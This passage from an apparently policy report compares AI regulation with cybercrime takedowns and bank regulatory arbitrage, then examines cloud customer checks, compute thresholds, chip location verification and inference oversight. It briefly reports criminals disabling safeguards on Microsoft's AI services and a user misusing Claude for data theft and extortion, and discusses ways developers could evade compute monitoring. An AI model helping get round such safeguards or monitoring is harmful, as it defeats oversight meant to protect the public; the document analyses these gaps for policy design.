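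Criminals also sell access to AI models. In early 2025 Microsoft named four men, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network it called Storm-2139. Microsoft said the network used stolen customer credentials to enter the company's AI services, disabled safeguards and resold the access to people who made abusive images, including fake nudes of celebrities. Microsoft sued in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website the network relied on. The seizure did not require Iran's help, but an American court is unlikely to be able to enforce a judgment against a defendant who stays in Iran.

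AI also makes it easier for fraudsters to work in foreign languages. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that a group probably based in Cambodia had used ChatGPT to write scam job offers in languages including German and Swahili. Many scams in South-East Asia come from guarded compounds, some of which hold trafficked workers. The UN's drugs and crime office reported in April 2025 that crackdowns in the region had pushed the operators themselves into remote areas and new countries, including some in Africa and the Pacific.

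Host governments can act when they want to. Anjum and Abdalla cite a 2026 Interpol operation against cybercrime in Africa that led to 1,462 arrests and recovered more than $105 million.

AI developers can often respond faster than any police force because they can close an account without a treaty. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned a user who used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. But a developer can see only what happens on its own systems, and it chooses which cases to publish. Such reports show that criminals use AI across borders, but they can't be used to measure how much crime AI has added.

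### Hackers and AI companies

Operators of anonymous nudify sites can reopen at a new web address as easily as operators of booters (DDoS-for-hire services) can, so regulators who seize these sites one at a time should expect the effects to last only weeks.

Most AI developers want to be publicly known, because they need investors, staff, well-known products and paying customers. A company that has spent billions on data centres also cannot reappear under another name in 19 hours. That is why Malaysia and Indonesia could win promises from X just by blocking Grok. The poor results of takedowns therefore don't show that large AI companies will escape regulation as easily as cybercriminals do.

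Regulators of lawful companies have weaker tools than the police for collecting evidence abroad. The Budapest Convention helps investigators collect evidence of crimes, but a regulator pursuing an administrative fine, as Greece did against Clearview, generally cannot use it. Breaches of most duties under the EU AI Act lead to fines of this kind. Governments could sign separate agreements for regulators, and Hui and colleagues' results suggest that a promise to share evidence would matter more than another shared list of prohibited acts.

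AI regulators also lack anything like the decoy servers that recorded attacks before and after each police operation. Those servers let Vu and colleagues see within weeks that the second round of seizures had not worked. If a developer moved an untested model to another country, the regulator would have no instrument to detect the move and might go on believing that its rule had succeeded.

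## What banking shows about regulatory arbitrage

Bank supervisors have records that AI regulators lack. Banks report their loans and capital every quarter, and supervisors record when a bank's requirements change. Many countries set their own banking rules, so researchers can compare banks that faced a stricter rule with banks that did not. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has published figures on lending between countries since 1983.

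### A third of the effect leaked

Capital is money that a bank gets from its shareholders or keeps from past profits instead of borrowing. It absorbs losses, so regulators require a minimum amount relative to the bank's assets, with risky assets counting for more. Raising capital usually costs a bank more than borrowing, so a higher minimum tends to reduce lending.

Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank it supervised, ranging from 8% to 23%. A foreign bank could lend in Britain through a subsidiary, which was a separate company subject to these requirements, or through a branch, which was legally part of the foreign bank. Regulators in the bank's home country set the branch's minimum, typically at 8%.

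*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) tracked 104 banks under the FSA's capital rules and 173 foreign branches exempt from them. When the FSA raised a bank's minimum capital requirement by one percentage point, growth in the bank's lending to non-financial businesses fell by 5.7 to 8 percentage points in total. For every 1% that regulated banks cut their lending to the industries a foreign branch served, the branch lent about 3% more.

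The branches were much smaller, so their extra 3% replaced only part of the lost lending. In round numbers, the regulated banks lent £1,000 billion and the branches £110 billion:

1. A stricter requirement leads the regulated banks to lend 1% less, a fall of £10 billion.
2. The branches lend 3% more, a rise of £3.3 billion.
3. Leakage is 3.3 / 10, or about a third, and total lending falls by £6.7 billion.

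The FSA might have raised requirements for banks that were already in trouble and would have cut their lending anyway. Aiyar and colleagues think this unlikely, because the FSA's reviews focused on how a bank was organised and managed, and because changes in a bank's bad loans did not predict changes in its requirement. They concede that they cannot rule it out completely.

A third is probably a low estimate of the total leakage, because it leaves out British companies that borrowed directly from banks abroad or sold bonds. Aiyar and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from the subsidiary's books to the branch's. This shift was larger than the one between unrelated banks, presumably because the group did not have to win a new customer.

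### Reciprocity as a repair

Basel III, the international banking standard that regulators agreed on after the 2008 financial crisis, addresses this kind of leakage through reciprocity, in which one authority agrees to apply another's rule to the firms it supervises. Reciprocity covers the countercyclical buffer, an extra layer of capital that a national authority can require banks to hold during a lending boom, normally up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets.

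Suppose Britain raises its buffer from zero to 2%, and a French bank lends to British companies through a London branch:

1. The Bank of England announces the new rate for loans to British borrowers, usually a year before it takes effect.
2. The French authorities make French banks apply the British rate to their British loans. Basel III requires this for rates up to 2.5% and leaves it optional above that.
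3. The French bank averages the rates of all the countries where it lends, weighted by how much of its lending is in each. If Britain accounts for a quarter of its €200 billion in risk-weighted loans and every other country's rate is zero, the bank's own buffer is 0.25 × 2%, or 0.5%.
4. The bank must therefore hold 0.5% of €200 billion, or €1 billion, in extra capital. If it falls short, it faces limits on what it can pay its shareholders.

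That €1 billion is 2% of the bank's €50 billion in British loans, the same amount a British bank would have to hold against them. The branch therefore gains no advantage when Britain raises its buffer.

The evidence that reciprocity works is mostly indirect. Aiyar and colleagues see their results as a reason to adopt it, but their data end before Basel III, so they measured leakage without testing whether reciprocity reduces it. Reciprocity would not have covered the requirements they studied, because the FSA set those for individual banks, whereas the buffer applies to all lending in a country. Reciprocity also does not cover bond investors and other lenders that are not banks.

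The closest evidence comes from looser cooperation, in which supervisors agree to share information about international banks or inspect them together. *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025) reports that these agreements typically cover only about a quarter of an affected banking group's operations. It also summarises related studies by Beck, which found that groups took less risk overall when agreements covered more of their business, but moved some lending and risk to subsidiaries in countries outside the agreements. This resembles the displacement of cyberattacks that Hui and colleagues found.

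### Where the money goes

In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) tested whether banks moved money towards countries with lighter regulation. They combined three worldwide surveys of banking rules with data on lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007.

Foreign banks' lending and investment grew about 2.3 percentage points faster per year in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than in the country with the most, other things being equal. This is a large difference, since the average growth rate was 2.9%. Money also flowed from countries with strict capital rules, powerful supervisors and demanding audits to countries where these were weaker.

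Light regulation alone was not enough to attract banks, and its effect was much stronger in countries that protected property and creditors' rights well. Banks want freedom from supervision, but they also need courts that will make borrowers repay. In a simpler comparison of how much money each country received, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' rights raised annual growth in that money by about 6 percentage points, more than the difference between the strictest and lightest rules on bank activities.

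Houston and colleagues acknowledge that cause and effect could run the other way, because a government might change its banking rules in response to money entering or leaving. They tried to address this by using characteristics that might influence a country's rules without directly affecting bank flows, such as its latitude and ethnic diversity. But these characteristics could affect foreign investment in many ways besides through banking rules, so the tests are not very reassuring. The study is stronger evidence that bank flows and light regulation are correlated than that a particular rule drives away a particular amount of money.

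### Evidence that arbitrage can be benign

A bank might expand into a less regulated country to take risks that its home supervisor would rightly forbid, or because the rules at home prevent reasonable and profitable business.

The economists Andrew Karolyi and Alvaro Taboada tried to separate these motives by studying 916 deals between 1995 and 2012 in which a bank bought a majority of a bank in another country. They report in LSE Business Review that the buyers were more likely to come from countries with strong supervision, tight restrictions and high capital requirements, which suggests that arbitrage was one of the buyers' motives.

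But Karolyi and Taboada found little sign of a race to the bottom. Buyers from strict countries did not necessarily choose the countries with the weakest regulation. The target bank's share price and the two banks' combined value both rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country, possibly because a well-supervised parent brings better controls.

Share prices cannot settle the question, because shareholders can profit from risks whose costs would fall on taxpayers or a deposit insurance fund. A 2023 study by Karolyi and colleagues, which Beck and colleagues cite, is better evidence because it looked at risk to the whole banking system. It found that regulatory arbitrage reduced that risk in the target countries. But according to Beck and colleagues, most studies find that lending driven by arbitrage harms financial stability.

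Beck and colleagues' own study looks at the companies that borrow. Suppose a Spanish banking group has subsidiaries in Chile and Mexico, and Spain's supervisor signs a cooperation agreement with Mexico's. The group now has less room to take risks in Mexico, so it may lend more in Chile, even though nothing has changed there. Beck and colleagues examined 1,617 large loans, each made jointly by several banks, and found that subsidiaries in the same position as the Chilean one made bigger loans at lower interest rates.

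The extra money went mostly to sound companies and existing customers, who then invested more and earned higher profits. The estimated increase in loan size is so large that its direction is more believable than its exact amount. Beck and colleagues do not conclude that this kind of arbitrage is good overall. A country with looser supervision can get cheaper loans while other countries bear part of the risk, which may explain why some governments keep their standards loose. Ireland gained in much the same way when it attracted technology companies with light regulation.

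### The same rules under two supervisors

Two supervisors can produce different results even when they apply the same rules. This effect is hard to measure in banking because American banks can often choose their supervisor. If a lenient agency oversees many weak banks, weak banks may have chosen it, or its leniency may have made them weak.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by studying banks that could not choose who examined them next. After a 1994 law, state and federal examiners began taking turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. If state and federal examiners judged banks the same way, each group should have made about half of the downgrades.

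The table shows who changed the ratings between 1996 and 2010. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined its member banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examined the others.

| State-chartered banks | Downgrades by federal examiners | Downgrades by state examiners | Upgrades by federal examiners | Upgrades by state examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% | 35% | 65% |
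| Other banks | 60% | 40% | 46% | 54% |
| All | 62% | 38% | 45% | 55% |

Agarwal and colleagues write that federal examiners downgraded banks "almost twice as frequently" as state examiners, though the overall ratio is closer to 1.6. Banks also reported more overdue loans and held more capital during the federal examiners' turns.

State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their departments had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. States with a wider gap between state and federal ratings had more bank failures, and individual banks with a wider gap were more likely to get into serious trouble later.

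The state supervisors' association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, objected strongly to a January 2012 draft in an open letter, CSBS (2012). It pointed out that state and federal examiners share information and often work together, so a rating may not be the work of one agency alone. This is true, but cooperation should make the ratings more alike, so it does not easily explain why they differed. Agarwal and colleagues also got similar results when they excluded the larger banks that the two agencies examine jointly.

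CSBS's best argument was that a harsher rating is not necessarily a correct one. Local examiners may know that a bank can recover, and a downgrade during a recession could lead the bank to cut lending to a town that needs credit. The link between leniency and later failures counts against this argument, though states with many failures may also have had weaker economies. CSBS also complained that the draft opened with the collapse of Washington Mutual, which no state had supervised, but the 2013 version still uses that example.

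The rotation included only banks with one of the two best ratings, and most of them were small. The study therefore provides little evidence of how closely supervisors watched the giant banks at the centre of the 2008 crisis.

### How AIG got its supervisor

Before the crisis, some large American financial groups could choose who supervised the whole group. In January 2008, Federal Reserve staff investigated why no investment bank had chosen the Fed. According to Fortune's *Fed takes a flogging in FCIC report* (2011), firms mainly disliked the "comprehensiveness" of its supervision compared with that of other agencies. One alternative was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks (thrifts) and their parent companies. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the OTS in 2007. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, write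 that Countrywide's previous supervisors had become more critical of its lending.

The most famous client of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was American International Group (AIG), a huge insurer. In December 1999 the OTS let AIG open a savings bank. The stated purpose was to sell more financial products to consumers, mainly by telephone and mail, according to the agency's *OTS Grants AIG Federal Charter* (1999). Because AIG owned the bank, the OTS became responsible for supervising the whole group, although the bank held only about a thousandth of AIG's assets.

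The danger came from another subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. These contracts pay the buyer if a borrower or a bundle of loans defaults, and many of the ones it sold covered bundles of American mortgages. The swaps worked much like insurance, but AIG did not have to set aside money for claims as an insurer would.

A law passed in 2000 exempted the swaps from regulation by the agencies that oversee securities and futures. Insurance Journal (2011), citing the crisis commission's findings, reports that the law also stopped state insurance regulators from overseeing them. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which monitored the government's bailouts, noted that the OTS examined Financial Products but had no regulatory authority over its swaps.

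European regulators could not fill the gap either. EU law called for a supervisor of the whole group, and the OTS worked to persuade European officials that it qualified, according to ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up to the Job?*. In January 2007 the OTS learned that the Europeans had accepted its supervision as equivalent to their own. They then regulated Financial Products only where its business overlapped with AIG's French bank. But in his testimony to the panel, *Statement of Michael E. Finn*, OTS official Finn (2010) stressed that the decision gave the OTS no new powers over AIG. The Europeans had relied on a foreign supervisor that lacked the powers to do the job, which is the reverse of reciprocity, where a home regulator applies a foreign country's stricter rule.

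The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) did notice some problems at AIG. In March 2006 it told the company's board that the Financial Products unit had weaknesses in its stress tests and records, and in 2007 it urged AIG to reconsider the assumptions in its models. It downgraded AIG's supervisory rating in March 2008. Six months later AIG could not meet its trading partners' demands for cash, and the Federal Reserve rescued it with an initial loan of $85 billion.

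In March 2009 the acting head of the OTS, Scott Polakoff, told the Senate that the agency should have made AIG stop selling the swaps, as Wutkowski reported for Reuters. An order would have had to come early to do much good, since AIG, according to Finn, wrote most of its swaps between 2003 and 2005 and stopped in December 2005, when it already had $80 billion of them. Polakoff's admission is hard to reconcile with the claim that the OTS had no authority over the swaps. The agency probably had some influence through its supervision of the parent company but failed to see why it should use that influence. Polakoff told a House hearing that the agency "did not foresee" how risky the swaps would become, according to CBS News.

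In the popular account, which LAist gives under the heading "Shopping For Regulators", AIG chose a weak regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which depended on fees from the firms it oversaw. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also concluded that AIG's choice of a weak regulator contributed to its failure. The official inquiries leave little doubt that the OTS was poorly suited to supervise AIG and that nobody properly supervised the company's credit default swaps.

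It is much less certain that AIG opened a savings bank to escape supervision of its swaps. Financial Products had been in business since about 1990, and AIG wrote most of the dangerous swaps several years after it opened the savings bank. A different supervisor might also have missed the danger or lacked the power to act on it. Countrywide is a better example of regulator shopping, because it changed supervisors after its previous ones began to object.

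Officials also disagreed about what caused AIG's collapse. State-regulated insurers in the group had lent out securities and invested the cash they received in mortgages. At *Senate Hearing 111-69*, Polakoff said this had contributed significantly to the crisis, while New York's insurance regulator, Eric Dinallo, blamed Financial Products. Each man blamed a business that the other's agency was supposed to supervise. The Congressional Oversight Panel called Financial Products the primary cause but found that the securities lending made a private rescue much harder.

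Congress abolished the OTS through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which divided its powers among other agencies and brought most swaps under regulation. The OTS had already stopped supervising AIG as a group after the 2008 rescue. According to Finn, once the government took its 80% stake, AIG no longer met the legal definition of a savings bank's holding company. In July 2012 SIGTARP, the inspector general for the bailout programme, wrote that AIG's non-insurance businesses had lacked a consolidated banking regulator for more than two years (*AIG Remains in TARP*, 2012). ThinkAdvisor's *AIG Has Been Federally Regulated Since September* (2012) reports that the Federal Reserve took over that September, apparently because the Treasury had cut its stake to 15.9%. The Federal Reserve could do so because AIG still owned its small savings bank.

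### From bank branches to cloud regions

Foreign cloud regions resemble the foreign branches in the British study because each lets a company serve customers in a strict country from a place where another country's rules apply. A developer that moves a model from a data centre in Frankfurt to one in Singapore is acting much like a banking group that moves a loan from its subsidiary's books to its branch's. But AI services may move more easily than loans, because a branch needs staff who know local borrowers, while a data centre can serve users without such staff.

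Regulators shouldn't assume that a third of an AI rule's effect will leak. The British figure depended on the size of the branches, whose lending was only 11% of the regulated banks'. If the branches' lending had been a third of the banks', and they had still lent 3% more for every 1% that the banks cut, leakage would have reached 100%. Their response would probably have weakened as they grew, though. An AI regulator could still learn something useful just by measuring how many of its residents already use services outside its rules.

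The EU AI Act covers foreign providers directly, so any leakage through a cloud region in Singapore would come from weak enforcement rather than a legal exemption.

The work of Houston and colleagues suggests that a well-run country with light rules is likely to attract more business from large AI developers than a lawless one, because a developer with billions of dollars of equipment needs reliable electricity and courts that enforce contracts. Operators of nudify sites, who own little and hide their names, need good courts less.

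The American bank ratings are a warning for the EU, where national authorities will enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. These authorities will differ in staff and funding, and some may hesitate to punish a large local employer. The EU could measure such differences by having two countries' authorities assess the same systems in turn, as the American examiners did with banks.

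Reciprocity would be harder to copy for AI. It works in banking because every bank has a home supervisor that can set its capital requirements, and supervisors measure capital in roughly the same way. No US federal agency has general power to make an American developer meet the EU's evaluation duties. Regulators also have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and training compute is only a rough substitute.

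Bank supervisors can also make threats that AI regulators cannot. A bank needs a licence to take deposits, and it relies on the central bank for payments and emergency loans. Most AI developers need no licence, and no public body controls anything essential to their work. They depend on chips and cloud services, but private companies supply those.

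## Using cloud and chip companies as checkpoints

A government can require chip and cloud companies to check who uses their products. Banks already do similar work by identifying customers and reporting suspicious payments, and airlines do it by checking passengers' names. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out how cloud companies could play this role in AI regulation, and a lot of later work builds on its analysis.

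Compute is easier to check than the other things a developer needs. Someone can email an algorithm across a border, but a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building with a lot of power. Inspectors can count the chips, and the chips' owner can refuse to let someone use them. Few companies make the best chips, and few can host a frontier training run.

These companies also have connections that a regulator lacks. A cloud company deals with its customers in every country where it operates, and a chip maker could maintain a remote connection to a chip after exporting it. A cloud company can also cut off service at any time, whereas a government has little control over a chip once the buyer has it.

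### Customer checks by cloud companies

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a supplier to establish who a customer is and who owns it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such rules for cloud companies in the US. The government would set a compute threshold that covers frontier developers and few others, and would keep adjusting it. It would also tell cloud companies what to record and which customers to report, hire enough experts to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt it.

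Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to identify their customers, protect models from theft, verify what large customers were doing, and cut off those who broke the rules. According to their research, which included interviews with six cloud companies, most of the necessary data already exists.

| Information | Does the cloud company have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
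| Number of chips rented, and for how long | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Usually | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| The customer's code and training data | No, by design | Does not apply |

The government would see little of this. A cloud company would keep the records and report a customer only when the law required it, for example when the customer crossed the threshold or seemed to be breaking a rule.

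Few customers would come close to a high threshold. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, if the chips reached 34% of their top speed. Applying the same 34% to the H100's peak 16-bit speed gives about 38,000 chips, but either number is far more than an ordinary business rents.

Cloud companies find it harder to tell what a customer is doing with the chips. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 large customers, ten of whom are training a model they should report, and its software is right 95% of the time. The software would flag nine or ten of those customers, but also about 50 of the other 990, so about five out of six alerts would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest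 asking large customers to declare what they are doing, and using the software to choose which declarations to check more closely.

The US government tried to introduce part of such a scheme. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out an executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. The rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owners, and to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The department could have ordered them to cut off a customer or a whole country, but only in response to a pattern of cyberattacks.

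Critics said that checking every foreign customer would do little to stop hackers, would intrude on privacy and would make American clouds less competitive. Heim and colleagues thought the rule was too narrow because it ignored American customers, whose models could be just as dangerous. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The identity checks also had a legal basis in a 2021 order about cyberattacks, but the reports on AI training depended on Biden's order alone.

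The proposal would probably not have covered ByteDance's plan to rent chips in Malaysia, because Aolani is a South-East Asian company, not an American one. The November 2026 rule instead reaches such companies through their chip suppliers.

A KYC scheme also works badly when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm or close partners. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in developers that rent from them. Such companies could lose money by reporting a violation. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and a register of chip sales, which inspectors could compare with the chips they find on site.

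Foreign customers have reason to worry about privacy. A French company might not want an American cloud company to tell Washington what it is training, and Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the US. Heim and colleagues reply that only a few large companies would cross the threshold, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals. They also suggest that a cloud company could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would pass on whatever the two governments had agreed to share. That could work between France and the US, but it would be little use if the customer's government wanted to hide the training run.

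### Splitting work to stay below a limit

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Some criminals responded by splitting large sums into deposits below the limit, which is called structuring. US law now treats structuring as a crime in itself, and a bank must add together the cash transactions it knows one person made on the same day.

A limit on compute has the same weakness. Suppose cloud companies must report any customer that uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and four subsidiaries of one group each use 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> at a different cloud company. None of the four cloud companies has anything to report, but the group has used 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total.

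The remedy is to add up the computing that companies with the same owner use across all providers. Cloud companies would identify each customer's ultimate owner and report use above a lower threshold, say 10<sup>25</sup> operations, to a single body. If four subsidiaries of one group each used a different provider, that body would receive four reports naming the same owner and could ask the group what it was training. The total would not prove a violation, because the subsidiaries might have trained four small models instead of one large one.

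Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies exchange this information among themselves, in a form that protects customers' secrets. But because these companies compete, sharing customer details could break antitrust law. Having a public body collect the information would avoid that problem, though its database would show who was building what, which would make it worth stealing.

Splitting a training run among cloud companies may also be impractical for the largest models. Each new generation has tended to need about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the limit is just above what today's largest models used, Heim and colleagues argue, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten cloud companies, and few companies could host even one share. This argument is persuasive for a model far above the limit, but a developer that needed 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>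 operations could stay under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> by using only two companies. Catching smaller violations would therefore depend on finding the common owner. That can be difficult, as with Megaspeed, which has been described as both a Singaporean and a Chinese company.

### Checking where a chip is

A cloud company cannot identify the user of a chip that smugglers have taken to another country. The chip itself may be able to reveal roughly where it is, because no signal travels faster than light, so the time it takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be.

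Modern AI chips contain a unique secret key. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the server measures how long the reply took. The greatest possible distance to the chip is

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

where *t* is the time for the whole round trip and *v* is the speed of the signal, which is about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 2 / 2 = 200 km away.

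The table applies the formula to a server in Singapore, using approximate straight-line distances.

| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 milliseconds |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 1,400 km | 14 milliseconds |
| Beijing | 4,500 km | 45 milliseconds |

Real replies are slower because cables take detours and equipment delays the signal. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimate. A chip 100 km away could reply in 1 millisecond at best, and if it took 2, the server would place it up to 200 km away. Radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, faster than light in fibre, so a cautious regulator would widen that limit to 300 km.

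Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A reply in 2 milliseconds rules out Beijing, but a reply in 50 milliseconds could come from Beijing or from Johor over a slow connection. A slow or missing reply would therefore justify an inspection but not a penalty.

Using several servers narrows the area where a chip could be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how to combine the servers' distance estimates and how records of past delays can help find the most likely location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still rates the method as relatively imprecise, but highly feasible within two to four years. Low precision matters little for telling whether a chip is in Johor or Beijing, but it matters more in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border.

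The technology for verifying a chip's location is already partly built. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), researchers have made a rudimentary version work on H100 chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which measures communication delays to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia would then be the first to know that a chip had moved, so the law would have to specify when the company must tell the government.

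Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip. ByteDance's rented chips would pass, because they would be in Malaysia, where the exporter said they were. Location checks help against smuggling, but a government that also wanted to stop hidden tenants would need customer checks.

The main US proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in Congress in May 2025 and approved unanimously by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism need not be in the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and statements by companies as alternatives to timing a chip's replies.

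*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, points out a weakness in the inspection option. The bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced, so an owner who knew the date could prepare. The objection is sound, though the department could fix the problem by choosing surprise inspections.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet them. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word. Nvidia's work on its own version of what the bill requires makes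 his account easier to believe.

The Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of measures for the defence bill that would tighten chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support improves the Act's chances if the Act is in that group.

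### Training-compute thresholds

The EU and some US states use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The developer of a model above the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's Senate Bill 53 starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10<sup>26</sup>.

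Developers calculate their own training compute, and none of these laws requires a cloud company to confirm the total. A KYC scheme could provide a second figure, because the number of chips a developer rented and how long it rented them set an upper limit on the training it could have done.

Technical progress weakens any fixed compute threshold. *Beyond Training* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three a year on the most demanding tests. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and would drop below the EU threshold soon afterwards. Developers can also keep their own training runs small by building on existing models.

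Defenders of thresholds can reply that new abilities and dangers tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. A threshold would cover those models, and regulators would have perhaps two years to study them before smaller models matched them. The Commission can also change the EU threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Heim and colleagues suggest also looking at other signs of danger, such as training on biological data or the ability to act without supervision. These measures help only if regulators use the two years well, because anyone may be able to download the smaller models once they are released.

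A more basic problem is that a developer can make a model more capable without more training, by letting it reason for longer or try many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* illustrates this with an ability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10<sup>24</sup> if it does more work on each answer. The EU threshold, Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary approach all leave out the compute a model uses after training.

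### Checks on models in use

The September 2026 paper *Beyond Training*, by University of Chester computer scientist Samar Ansari, describes twenty mechanisms a government could use to oversee inference, the running of a trained model. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven restrict what the model or its users can do. Major AI providers already sell products that could support fifteen of the twenty mechanisms.

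Ansari judged which mechanisms would be central to regulation by a single state and which would be central to an agreement between several states. The table shows the eleven that Ansari judged central to one or both.

| Mechanism | One state | Several states by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each customer's use | Central | Supporting |
| Identifying account holders and tracing their requests | Central | Supporting |
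| Licensing access to a model | Central | Supporting |
| Filtering a model's output | Central | Supporting |
| Limiting how much a customer can use | Central | Supporting |
| Suspending a customer or switching off a model | Central | Supporting |
| Restricting the places where a model runs | Central | Central |
| Monitoring requests across data centres | Supporting | Central |
| Certificates from secure hardware about what ran on it | Supporting | Central |
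| Digital signatures on an AI agent's actions | Supporting | Central |
| Reports of tests of a model's abilities | Supporting | Central |

A single state is best at giving orders to companies on its territory. It can require a provider to filter outputs or suspend a customer, and fine it for refusing. Several states together can agree on whose evidence to trust. A certificate showing which model ran on a server in Singapore is of limited use to a French regulator that has to verify it alone. If France and Singapore recognise the same certifying body, both can rely on the certificate. They can also combine their records of cross-border requests, since each country would otherwise see only part of the activity.

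Restricting where a model runs is the only mechanism Ansari rates as central in both cases. But providers' records show the region they sent a request to, not the physical location of the chip that handled it. To be certain where a model ran, a regulator would have to combine those records with a check of the chip's location.

The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second expert rated how ready seven of the twenty mechanisms were and agreed exactly on five. A product that is already on sale can still fail against a determined opponent. Ansari considers thirteen of the mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, but none adequate against a government that runs a model on its own hardware. Checks by providers miss models that people download and run themselves.

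Privacy is a more serious objection to monitoring the use of AI models than to monitoring their training. Training records reveal something about a company's business, but a person's questions to a chatbot may reveal an illness or a crime. Ansari compares monitoring use to the surveillance of communications. A government could avoid the worst intrusions by collecting only the identities and total use of the largest customers. That would show who was running thousands of copies of a model, but not what they were using them for.

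### Clouds and chips outside the scheme

Customers who dislike these checks can look for a cloud company that doesn't do them. Heim and colleagues warn that if the US acted alone, both ordinary business and the riskiest projects might move to countries with less oversight, and the US would then see less than before. They call for research into how readily customers would move. This would give AI regulators something like the leakage estimates that economists have for banks.

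But a cloud company in a permissive country still needs advanced chips, and most of those come from the US and its allies. Heim and colleagues suggest selling these chips only to countries whose cloud companies carry out the checks. They acknowledge that this could hurt American chip makers and would work only while the US and its partners make the best chips.

Chips from other countries would weaken some checks more than others. The Chip Security Act can bind only companies that sell chips under US export law, so it could not require location reporting for a Chinese chip in Malaysia. Malaysia could apply a KYC law to every data centre on its territory, whoever made the chips, but its government would have to be willing to do so.

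Developers may also stop needing one large data centre. In 2024 Heim and colleagues could assume that a large training run required chips in the same place, which made the run easy to notice. *Beyond Training* describes newer methods that need much less communication between sites, so the activity at each site can look like ordinary computing. Software that looks for a training run's typical power use or network traffic would then miss it. Billing records would still show how many chips each customer rented and for how long, so adding up the use of customers with the same owner could still work across commercial clouds. It would not work for a group that pooled its own chips in several countries, because no cloud company would have billing records for those chips.

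## Coordinating regulators and putting pressure on permissive states

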